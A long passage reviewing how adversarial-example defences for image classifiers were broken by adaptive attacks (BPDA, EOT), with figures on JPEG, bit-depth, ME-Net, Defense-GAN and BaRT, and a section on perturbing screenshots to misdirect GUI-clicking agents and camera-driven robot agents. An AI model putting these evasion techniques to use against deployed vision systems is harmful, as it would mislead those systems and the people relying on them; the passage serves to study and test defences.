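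PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model, PixelCNN, considers more probable. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an end-to-end attack because the gradients would vanish through the search and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoids these problems by running the search on the forward pass and replacing it with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on the forward pass too, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

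Defense-GAN turned out to be the hardest to break. It trains a generator $G$ that turns random codes $z$ into images of handwritten digits, and it classifies the generated image closest to the input:

$$x \;\mapsto\; f\big(G(z^*)\big), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|$$

In the defence's original paper, the attack differentiated through the whole search for $z^*$. With no limit on the perturbation, it should have succeeded 100% of the time, but it fooled the weakest model 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

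Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the idea behind the defence could work even if the search were perfect. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs by solving

$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ pushes the classifier towards a wrong label and $c$ sets how hard. This requires differentiating through the generator only once per step, so the gradients survive. They succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier requires. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then get it wrong.

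The real search, however, lands slightly away from the best code, and that small shift is enough to spoil these adversarial examples. BPDA left the actual defence with 55% accuracy. Defense-GAN therefore seems to owe part of its remaining robustness to a poor optimiser, which is an odd basis for a defence. Its accuracy under attack was still well above the other purifier's.

Athalye and colleagues could not break every defence they examined. Two of the nine papers were based on adversarial training, and the team could not reduce the claimed accuracy of either. Of the seven with obfuscated gradients, they broke six completely and Defense-GAN partially.

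### Which original figures held up

The original figures reproduced for the transformations of Guo and colleagues and for adversarially trained thermometer encoding, but robustness to one attack did not carry over to stronger ones.

Athalye and colleagues do not report repeating the original attacks on the other three defences, so part of the fall in accuracy could come from errors in rebuilding them. That seems very unlikely for random resizing and padding, where the code was public and the transformation is simple. It is a little more plausible for PixelDefend, because they used a later generative model, PixelCNN++, for which trained weights were available. That substitution alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 46% to 9%, but nobody reports testing the original attack on the substituted version.

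### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one. They dropped none of the defences after seeing the results.

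ME-Net, later a baseline in the evaluation of Sabre, is the closest of the thirteen defences to the transformations of Guo and colleagues. It deletes a random share of an image's pixels, then fills the gaps with matrix estimation, which assumes that an image has a simple underlying structure. The classifier trains on many such reconstructions. The ME-Net paper tested the defence with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks, including PGD with BPDA, and concluded that it was sound.

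Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the PGD and BPDA attack on models that ME-Net's authors supplied, using CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 35% for the standard model and 50% for the adversarially trained one, consistent with the published results. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step (EOT), and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The defence, its weights and the budget stayed the same, so only the change in attack can explain the drop. With adversarial training alone, the same network keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net had again made an adversarially trained model weaker.

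The original test dealt with randomness by restarting the attack several times. A restart changes where the search begins, but each step still follows the gradient for a single mask. ME-Net also presented two further adaptive attacks. Both used more knowledge of the defence than plain PGD with BPDA but were less effective, so they were probably poorly designed.

ME-Net had some benefit. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the bare classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinarily trained classifier normally falls to about zero. Training on masked and reconstructed images may have taught the network somewhat more robust features. A variant with a slower reconstruction method ended at 13% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that variant with adversarial training, which would have taken around ten years of processor time.

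Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Without the defence, the strongest base model kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. With it, the reported accuracy was 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the blending and about 57% against an adaptive one. The main text and the appendix described the adaptive attack differently, so Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to find out which version was used. The code generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged them, but averaging failed adversarial examples doesn't usually produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran gradients through all the blends together at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points higher than without the defence.

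No one had tested the third input transformation, the robust sparse Fourier transform, against an adaptive attack. It keeps only an image's largest frequency coefficients and rebuilds the image from them, as a defence against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. The original paper claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels. That should have raised doubts, because altering 25 pixels can be enough to change which digit a person sees. Every step of the transformation is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues needed neither BPDA nor EOT. They put the transformation and the classifier into one program and ran a standard attack on it. The attack needed a median of 14.8 altered pixels, compared with about 15 on an undefended model.

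None of these attacks required a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues think that authors often reuse the attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how their own defence differs. The ME-Net evaluation, for example, used BPDA, which suits the reconstruction step, but left out EOT, which suits the random masks. BPDA can also be the wrong choice, because it works poorly against long chains of random transformations such as BaRT's.

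Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message. This is good evidence that the attacks had no serious errors, because the teams were best placed to find a mistake and had both a motive and the material to do so.

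### Claims limited to an uninformed attacker

A defender has a reasonable reply to much of this. If a paper claims robustness only against attackers who don't know about the transformation, an informed attack doesn't test that claim. Guo and colleagues can point to their definition of gray-box and to the fact that their figures reproduced. Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote that, according to Guo and colleagues, the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process.

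The reply doesn't help most of the defences above. Thermometer encoding, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN, ME-Net and random resizing all came with claims about white-box attackers. It also sits badly with some of what Guo and colleagues wrote. They set out to build defences that are "still effective in settings in which the adversary has information on the defense strategy", and criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle. They also argued that a complex, random transformation is hard to attack even for someone who knows it. Those are claims about informed attackers, and the experiments offered no support for them. (They did list attacks designed for their transformations as future work.)

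Even if we accept the narrow claim, the published figures are still upper bounds, because some uninformed attacks are stronger than others. Athalye and colleagues showed this with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how the distances from an input to its neighbours are distributed. The detector's developers had not proposed it as a defence, but their own adaptive attack on it had failed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as benign, compared with 98% of clean ones.

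High confidence might well have mattered for the image transformations too. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting $\kappa$ for how far the wrong class must outscore the right one, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero. A little smoothing can easily push an example back if it only just crosses the decision boundary. They did enlarge the perturbations afterwards to reach the chosen dissimilarity, which would have added some margin, but this is cruder than optimising for a larger margin directly. An uninformed attacker with a larger $\kappa$ might have done better, and neither they nor Athalye and colleagues report trying it on these defences.

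"Uninformed" attackers also differ in how much they can guess. An attacker who doesn't know which transformation a system uses can still guess that it compresses or resizes images, since many systems do so for ordinary reasons, and can use EOT to average over a few likely transformations. The gray-box figures apply to an attacker who has a network's full weights but never considers that the image might be filtered first. Such attackers may exist, but they are unlikely to be typical.

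### JPEG and blur on newer systems

The same simple filters have reappeared in tests of systems that act on what they see. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked agents that control simulated robots from camera images. These agents contain a world model, a learned compact simulation of how the scene changes, which helps them choose actions. The defence experiments covered JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and added Gaussian noise, on eight tasks. The measure was recovery, the share of lost performance that a filter restores:

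$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's score. A recovery of 1 means the filter restores clean performance, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it lowers the score further.

JPEG and median filtering recovered the most against static attacks. Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker compute or approximate gradients through the filter, as in BPDA and EOT. Recovery dropped, and it dropped most for JPEG and median filtering. Gaussian noise lost less, but only because its recovery was already weak, and sometimes negative, against static attacks. A small gap between static and adaptive results therefore does not by itself show that a defence is good.

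The adaptive scores may still overstate how well the filters work, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over single-step attacks and ten-step PGD, and BPDA often needs far more steps. Among the tasks, the filters helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate, where the large shapes remain visible after smoothing. They helped least with balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because smoothing blurs the thin pole the agent has to track.

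Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, studied models that take a screenshot and output the coordinates of where to click. They altered the screenshot by up to 16/255 per colour value and measured how often the click missed the correct element or, in the targeted version, landed on one the attacker chose. They also tested the attack when JPEG compression or Gaussian blur was applied to the finished adversarial screenshot before the model received it.

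| Attack on the screenshot | Success without a filter | Success after JPEG or blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the click miss | 73–75% | 13–21% |
| Move the click to a chosen element | 45–63% | 2–5% |

The filters reduce accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 percentage points, so they may themselves cause some of the remaining misses. The attack took no account of JPEG or blur, and Ran and Zhao label the test "non-adaptive" and leave adaptive defences to future work. The excellent results for both filters are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who expects them, as are Guo and colleagues' gray-box figures for their defences.

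An adaptive version would not be hard to run. Gaussian blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so the attacker can compute its derivatives exactly and needs no approximation. JPEG would need BPDA, which substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and the identity function was a good enough approximation in 2018. Both filters are fixed, so the attacker does not have to average over randomness. Ran and Zhao already run 100 steps of PGD through the model, and including the blur would add little computation to each step.

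## Changing the strength and randomness of the transformation

Most transformations have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of bits, the JPEG quality or the blur width. A published accuracy usually comes from one setting. Repeating the measurement at other settings shows how widely the result holds, and sometimes how much of it depended on the setting the authors chose.

### What a strength setting does

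Bit-depth reduction with $b$ bits rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest of a set of levels spaced $\Delta = 1/(2^b-1)$ apart. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255, or about 0.031, to a pixel.

| Bits | Clean pixel | Clean pixel after rounding | Attacked pixel after rounding | Remaining perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
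| 5 | 0.40 | 0.387 | 0.419 | 0.032 |

At 3 bits, the perturbation disappears from the first pixel and grows more than fourfold in the second. At 5 bits, the levels are only 0.032 apart, so nearly every attacked pixel moves up one level and the perturbation remains.

If clean values are spread evenly between the levels, a shift $\epsilon$ smaller than $\Delta$ carries a pixel over a boundary with probability $\epsilon/\Delta$, and the pixel then jumps by $\Delta$. Rounding therefore leaves the average change at $(\epsilon/\Delta)\times\Delta = \epsilon$ but raises the root-mean-square change to $\sqrt{\epsilon\Delta}$, which at 3 bits is 0.067, about twice the original. 3-bit rounding erases the change in 78% of pixels and enlarges it in the other 22%, which can ruin a pattern that the attacker tuned pixel by pixel. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can target the roughly 44% of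 pixels that lie within 0.031 of a boundary and make any of them jump by 0.143.

JPEG rounds frequency coefficients instead, which is more likely to remove a small perturbation. Most of a photograph's high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, which is a rounding level, so they tend to round back to zero after a small perturbation. According to *Countering Adversarial Examples*, a perturbation within $\epsilon$ changes any one coefficient of an 8×8 block by at most $8\epsilon$, which suggests a rounding step of $16\epsilon$. For a budget of 8/255, the step is 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

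This is the worst case, though. A perturbation that spreads evenly over all 64 frequencies changes each coefficient by only about $\epsilon$, so a step of 16 is enough. In the standard brightness table, the steps run from 1 to 12 at quality 95, from 5 to 61 at quality 75 and from 20 to 242 at quality 25. Quality 95 should therefore let most of such a perturbation through, while quality 25 should remove most of it and much of the picture's detail.

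### Sweeps with static attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, ran an early sweep, although they were not testing defences. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples survive when someone prints and photographs them. They measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images $x'$ that the classifier gets right again after a transformation $t$:

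$$d = \frac{\#\{c(x)=y,\; c(x')\neq y,\; c(t(x'))=y\}}{\#\{c(x)=y,\; c(x')\neq y\}}$$

Here $\#$ counts the images that meet the conditions. The formula does not include the transformed clean image $t(x)$, so the destruction rate does not measure how much the transformation harms unattacked images.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" attacked an Inception v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, then varied the brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG quality of the attacked images. All the attacks were static. Changing brightness or contrast restored the correct classification for less than 5% of the adversarial images from the one-step attack and the basic iterative attack, and for less than 20% of those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80–90% of the images from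 iterative attacks, but no setting restored it for all of them. One-step perturbations survived the transformations best, even though one-step attacks are usually weaker than iterative ones on untransformed images.

In the photography experiment, the result depended on the perturbation budget. With the one-step attack, photographing destroyed 61% of adversarial images at a budget of 2/255 but only 12.5% at 16/255. The results do include clean accuracy, which fell from 85.3% to 79.8% in the 16/255 case. Each experiment used only 102 images.

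Kurakin and colleagues also compared randomly chosen images with ones whose adversarial versions the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence. At all four budgets, the confident examples survived photography more often than the random ones with the one-step attack, but less often with both iterative attacks. For the basic iterative attack at 16/255, the destruction rate was 60% for confident examples and 40% for random ones. They suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments that a photograph doesn't preserve. This makes it less certain that Guo and colleagues' static attacks would have done better with a larger confidence margin $\kappa$.

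### Sweeps with adaptive attacks

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested four random transformations both ways: JPEG compression at a random quality between 50 and 100, Gaussian blur with a random width of up to 2, random shifts in colour values, and conversion to greyscale with random weights for the three colours. The networks label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. They are scored by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area.

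On clean images, none of the four transformations changed the IoU by more than about 2%. Against a static iterative attack, all four raised it substantially, JPEG and blur most of all. The results hardly varied over nine trials with new random draws. Arnab and colleagues then averaged gradients over 10 draws per step (EOT) and treated JPEG as the identity on the backward pass (BPDA). Against this attack, JPEG and blur helped only marginally, and the two colour transformations gave no benefit. The nine trials had not revealed this weakness because they varied only the defence's random draws, not the attack.

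Image size shows the same pattern. At a budget of 8/255, an iterative attack computed at half resolution reduced a network's IoU at that resolution to 18% of its clean value, but had no measurable effect on the same network at full resolution. An attack computed over several resolutions reduced IoU to 20% of its clean value at half resolution and 17% at full resolution. Changing the resolution had therefore protected the network against an attack computed at a different resolution, but not against one computed over several.

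Perturbations tuned to JPEG or blur transferred poorly to a system that used greyscale or colour shifts, while those tuned to greyscale transferred best to systems that used other transformations. An attacker who doesn't know which transformation a system uses can therefore do fairly well by guessing, but success depends on which one they guess.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests a wider range of JPEG qualities, from 5 to 95. With a static iterative attack on a ResNet-50, only qualities 75 and 95 left the network vulnerable, which is roughly what the rounding steps predict. When an adaptive attack passed gradients through the compression, no quality gave high accuracy. At 8/255, the best settings were 15 and 25, with about 20% accuracy. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, no quality gave much protection against the adaptive attack, and quality 5 badly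 reduced accuracy on clean images.

The ImageNet tests in *Countering Adversarial Examples* include clean accuracy and accuracy under static and adaptive attacks. The static attack was iterative, with a budget of 4/255, and targeted a ResNet. The adaptive attack was BPDA with 1,000 iterations on Inception-v4. Because the attacks and models differ, the pairs of columns below are not directly comparable.

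| Defence | ResNet, clean | ResNet, static attack | Inception-v4, clean | Inception-v4, BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.4% | 9.5% | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 60.5% | 50.0% | 74% | 1% |
| Total variation minimisation | 58.2% | 48.8% | 74% | 0% |

Both filters reduce clean accuracy by 4 to 7 points. They recover most of the accuracy lost to the static attack, but almost none of the accuracy lost to BPDA.

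### How the choice of settings biases a result

Authors often report only one setting from a sweep. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, proposed replacing the usual majority vote over random transformations with a small classifier that uses the whole distribution of the network's outputs. For each attack, they chose the settings that gave the best recovery, "regardless of the deterioration in accuracy on clean images". The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for random pixel noise, with the noise limit on the scale from 0 to 255.

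| Attack used for tuning | Noise limit | Clean accuracy, vote | Recovery, vote | Clean accuracy, new classifier | Recovery, new classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step (FGSM) | 40 | 47.3% | 16.9% | 68.4% | 24.8% |
| Iterative (IGSM) | 40 | 47.3% | 26.5% | 68.8% | 37.7% |
| DeepFool | 7 | 97.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 95.8% | 85.5% | 97.5% | 87.6% |

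Clean accuracy here is measured only on images that the network classified correctly without a defence, and recovery is measured only on successful attacks. Without a defence, clean accuracy would therefore be 100% and recovery would be 0%.

In the first row, the defence improves overall accuracy only if more than 76% of these inputs are successful attacks. If the share of attacks is $a$, the undefended network gets $1-a$ of the inputs right, and the network with noise and voting gets $0.473(1-a) + 0.169a$. With the DeepFool settings, the threshold is about 2%. But a defender can't change the noise to suit each attack because, as Kou and colleagues note, nobody knows the type of attack beforehand.

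The selection rule probably also makes the new classifier look better than it is. Its clean accuracy is 21 points higher than voting's where the noise has already ruined the clean images, and less than 2 points higher where it hasn't. Kou and colleagues did publish the clean figures beside the recovered ones, so readers can see how much clean accuracy is lost. Their gradient-based attacks were static. They added a black-box test but left white-box attacks with EOT to future work.

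*Countering Adversarial Examples* used a more sensible rule. It searched for the JPEG-like rounding table that recovered the most adversarial images while losing less than 1% of clean accuracy. But it compared more than 300 combinations of settings on only 200 adversarial images, and with that many images an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points. The best of so many noisy scores is likely to be too high, so a defence chosen this way needs a final test on new images. An automated search, such as the one Sitawarin and colleagues ran over random transformations, has the same problem.

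The final version of that defence combines five networks, each suited to a different compression level, and kept 60% accuracy under BPDA. The paper's explanation is that one differentiable function can hardly approximate five transformations at once. But an attacker could avoid using a single function by treating each transformation as the identity and averaging the five gradients, much as EOT does, so the 60% may well be too high.

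Researchers who propose attacks have the opposite incentive. In *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks on Spatially Structured Tasks*, Liang and Pun (2026) tested attacks with a budget of 10/255 against JPEG at quality 90 and bit-depth reduction to 6 bits. On road scenes, where the clean mean IoU averaged 66.2% across nine networks, one of their strongest attacks reduced it to 6.6%. JPEG raised this to 7.6%, and bit-depth reduction left it at 6.6%. They conclude that the two defences have limited impact.

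Liang and Pun's result holds for the settings they tested, but those settings were so mild that the outcome was close to certain. With 6 bits, the levels are about 4 units apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so a shift of 10 units moves a pixel by two or three levels and rounding can't remove it. Guo and colleagues, whose defence Liang and Pun cite for this test, used 3 bits. At JPEG quality 90, the brightness quantisation steps range from 2 to 24, and most are too small to absorb a perturbation of 10 units. The test was meant to compare attacks, and mild settings are realistic for a system that has to label every pixel, but the results give little information about stronger filters.

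The choice of strength also matters when a defence serves as a baseline. *DRIFT* (2025) compares its new defence with JPEG at qualities 75 and 50, and with BaRT applying 5 or 10 random transformations. Earlier work had used JPEG at those qualities, so the choice need not have been meant to weaken the baseline. However, those qualities are milder than the best settings in the 2025 sweep, and the original BaRT draws on 25 transformations. It would be fairer to compare robustness at each baseline's best setting under the same attack.

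The attack's settings can also affect the results. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) compares attacks on ordinary images with attacks on already compressed images, and argues that compression makes the attacks stronger. The text describes the perturbation budgets as identical, but the listed default for the one-step attack is 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.02 after JPEG at quality 55. For PGD, the defaults are 2/255 with 5 iterations on ordinary images, and 0.02 (about 5/255) with 10 iterations after compression. If the experiments used these defaults, some of the apparent amplification may come from a larger budget and a longer attack. Anyone repeating the work would first need to establish which settings were used.

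Even with equal budgets, the attack that works best at one setting may not work best at another. *Keep It Real* handles this well by reporting the most effective of several adaptive attacks for each type of compression model. If a sweep uses the same attack throughout, a setting that only disrupts the attack's gradients can appear to protect the classifier.

### Whether the defence is random enough to need EOT

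Random defences have a second kind of strength, the amount of variation between draws. Earlier re-evaluations had used EOT to break these defences, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the randomness mostly failed to stop even ordinary PGD.

They first rotated each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees before classification. To compare attacks fairly, they allowed each one 50 gradient computations, counted as $k \times m$ for $k$ steps of PGD with $m$ random draws per step. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack with 10 steps and 5 draws per step and the attack with 50 steps and one draw per step both succeeded every time, or 99% of the time when the attacker had to reach a chosen wrong class.

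Gao and colleagues took the official code from earlier attacks on five randomised defences, set the number of draws to one, and adjusted the step size and number of steps.

| Defence | With EOT: gradient computations | With EOT: success | Without EOT: gradient computations | Without EOT: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
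| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

Against the other three defences, PGD without EOT succeeded in 96.1% to 100% of cases. One of the three, stochastic activation pruning, randomly drops signals inside the network and does not change the image.

PGD can do this because it already draws a new transformation at every step. If the steps are small, no single draw moves the image far, and changes that work under most transformations add up while the others tend to cancel, so a long run does some of the averaging that EOT does explicitly. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, Gao and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001.

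This changes the explanation for some of the original failures. Xie and colleagues' ensemble attack, which used preset patterns, needed new patterns at each step and enough steps more than it needed EOT. The result also suggests a simple check for anyone who repeats such a test, which is to run the ordinary attack with more and smaller steps.

Gao and colleagues base the word "most" in their conclusion on five defences, all of which had already been broken. The five don't include ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues weakened by adding EOT. Nobody reports whether a longer PGD run with smaller steps would have weakened ME-Net as much.

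EOT helps when the randomness is large enough. Gao and colleagues showed this with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image. The method was devised for proving robustness, but they used it as an ordinary defence. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, PGD without EOT did well if it ran for longer. With 0.5, 100 steps with 10 draws per step reached the chosen class for 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step, which takes the same number of gradient computations. Against BaRT's noise injection alone, plain PGD already worked so well that EOT could add almost nothing.

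### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A designer might respond by adding more randomness. But a network that has never seen heavily distorted images misclassifies many of them, so the designer has to fine-tune it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this takes away the protection. They call a classifier $F$ invariant to a defence if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } \theta \text{ and every image } x$$

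If this held exactly, it would also hold for adversarial images. The transformation would then not change any predictions, and an attack on the undefended classifier would work just as well on the defended one.

Real networks are only partly invariant, so Gao and colleagues used a small example to study the intermediate cases. The input is a single number $x$. Its class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and within each class $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. An attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, so it shifts the data by 1 on average as well as adding noise.

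Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi'(u) = \Phi(u/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$ for its noisier version. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack:

$$\text{no defence: } \frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)} \qquad \text{defence, no retraining: } \frac{\Phi'(-\epsilon)+\Phi'(2-\epsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)} \qquad \text{retrained: } \frac{\Phi'(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi'(1)}$$

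Retraining here means moving the decision boundary by 1 to cancel the average shift. If the classifier also takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise averages out and the first formula applies again. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, robustness strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant.

Numbers make the effect easier to judge. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the formulas give:

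| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, of all inputs | Correct under attack, of those correct before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column follows the theorem, but the middle column shows the opposite trend. Accuracy under attack, as a share of all inputs, is lowest when the defence is "most robust", and retraining raises it. The same reversal occurs for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The defence appears to help in the last column because it causes mistakes on clean inputs, often those nearest the boundary, and these inputs are then excluded from the count. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the observed robustness to errors that the defence introduces. Still, the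 theorem doesn't show that retraining lowers robust accuracy in the usual sense.

It also depends on the shift. If $\theta$ had a mean of zero, the boundary would not be displaced, so retraining would have nothing to correct, and only the change from single draws to majority voting would remain. The proof covers one input dimension, two symmetrical classes and a linear classifier, so experiments are needed to test whether anything similar happens in real networks.

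### Fine-tuning on transformed images

Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations in sequence and fine-tuned the network on the transformed images. They attacked the network before, during and after fine-tuning. The attacks included the defence in their gradient calculations, used BPDA for the steps without usable derivatives, and limited perturbations to 8/255. Each prediction was the majority vote over 500 random draws of the transformations.

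Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy under the defence to more than 90%, but it also raised the success rate of both targeted and untargeted attacks to nearly 100%. The defence fails here even if one accepts the objection to the theorem's measure, because robust accuracy is close to zero when an untargeted attack succeeds on nearly all the images that the network had classified correctly.

With Gaussian noise, the trade-off was clear but less complete. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards. Part of the earlier resistance is probably worthless, because a network that heavy noise has made useless will rarely output the attacker's chosen class.

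The experiments used at most six transformations because training with BaRT's full set of 25 required too much compute. Gao and colleagues observe that BaRT may not get stronger with more transformations, but the result for the full version is extrapolated from these smaller sets. They released their code, so others could check the extrapolation.

Guo and colleagues had found that training on transformed images helped a lot, which seems to contradict all this. The two findings fit together if we split robust accuracy into two factors. Let $A$ be the defended network's clean accuracy and $s$ the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds. If attacks never turn a wrong answer into a right one, then

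$$R = A(1-s)$$

Training on transformed images raises $A$. Against Guo and colleagues' static attacks, $s$ stayed moderate because the attacker had computed the perturbation without the transformation, so $R$ rose. Against Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack, $s$ rose to nearly 1, so the gain in $A$ made no difference to $R$. *Countering Adversarial Examples* reports a similar improvement against static attacks for JPEG. Networks fine-tuned on compressed images classified compressed adversarial images better than the original network did, though a network tuned to quality 50 did badly on uncompressed photographs.

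Such training isn't strictly necessary, even against static attacks. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) applied random transformations to already-trained networks and found some benefit against attackers who ignored the transformations. One of the defences was Guo and colleagues' cropping, and another combined random changes with Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing. Adaptive attacks defeated all three defences in the comparison.

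Arnab and colleagues' results point to a gap in the argument from invariance. Transforming clean images hardly changed their network's output, but transforming adversarial images changed it a great deal. A network can therefore be nearly invariant on natural images without being invariant everywhere, and a defence could in principle exploit the difference. In their tests, EOT removed most of this difference by searching for perturbations that survive the transformation. Gao and colleagues accept that such a defence is possible and suggest that future defences should confine the variation to adversarial inputs.

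They also suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving the task. A system that recognises spoken keywords might pick one of several frequency bands, each sufficient on its own. An attacker would then have to spread the same budget over all the bands. They concede that random transformations hinder an attacker who can query the system only a few times.

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the trade-off or repeated the fine-tuning experiment with all of BaRT's transformations. In the main follow-up, Lucas and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues and conclude that defences often keep their robustness without randomness. They advise avoiding randomness where possible and also testing a deterministic version of any defence that includes it. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2020 that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled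 reason for it. A deterministic version also makes the effects of changing parameters much easier to interpret, because the defence's random draws can no longer cause differences in accuracy between settings.

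## Rebuilding the Barrage of Random Transforms without its code

The team that designed BaRT published neither its full code nor its trained network, so nobody else can rerun the original test. Anyone who wants to check the result has to rebuild the defence. Two groups did, and both had to change it.

### Twenty-five weak defences in a row

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried to build a strong defence, BaRT, from transformations they knew attackers could beat individually. According to NVIDIA's post about the same work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team reliably defeated each transformation when it was used alone.

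The pool holds 25 transformations in ten groups. Five groups have one member each: coarser colours, JPEG compression, a whirlpool-like swirl, added noise, and a random disturbance of the image's frequencies. The others cover zooming (2 transformations), shifts in colour space (4), contrast (3), partial or full conversion to grey (4), and smoothing or denoising (7). For each image, BaRT works like this:

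1. Pick $k$ of the ten groups at random, and one transformation from each.
2. Put the chosen transformations in a random order.
3. Draw random settings for each one, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95, or a crop of 10 to 50 pixels from each edge.
4. Apply them one after another and pass the result to the classifier.

With $k=10$, every group is used, which allows about 2.4 billion different chains, not counting the settings drawn for each transform. The designers chose the ranges for these settings by eye, checking that they could still tell what was in ten training images. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on transformed ImageNet photographs.

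NVIDIA reports top-1 accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy, and top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five the network rates most likely.

| Network | Clean, top-1 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
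| BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The 24-fold improvement that Raff and colleagues report is 36% divided by 1.5%. The same comparison in top-5 accuracy gives a factor of about ten. Such ratios depend heavily on the small denominator, which here came from a network trained to withstand one-step attacks, not PGD. The gain of 34.5 percentage points is still large and describes the result better.

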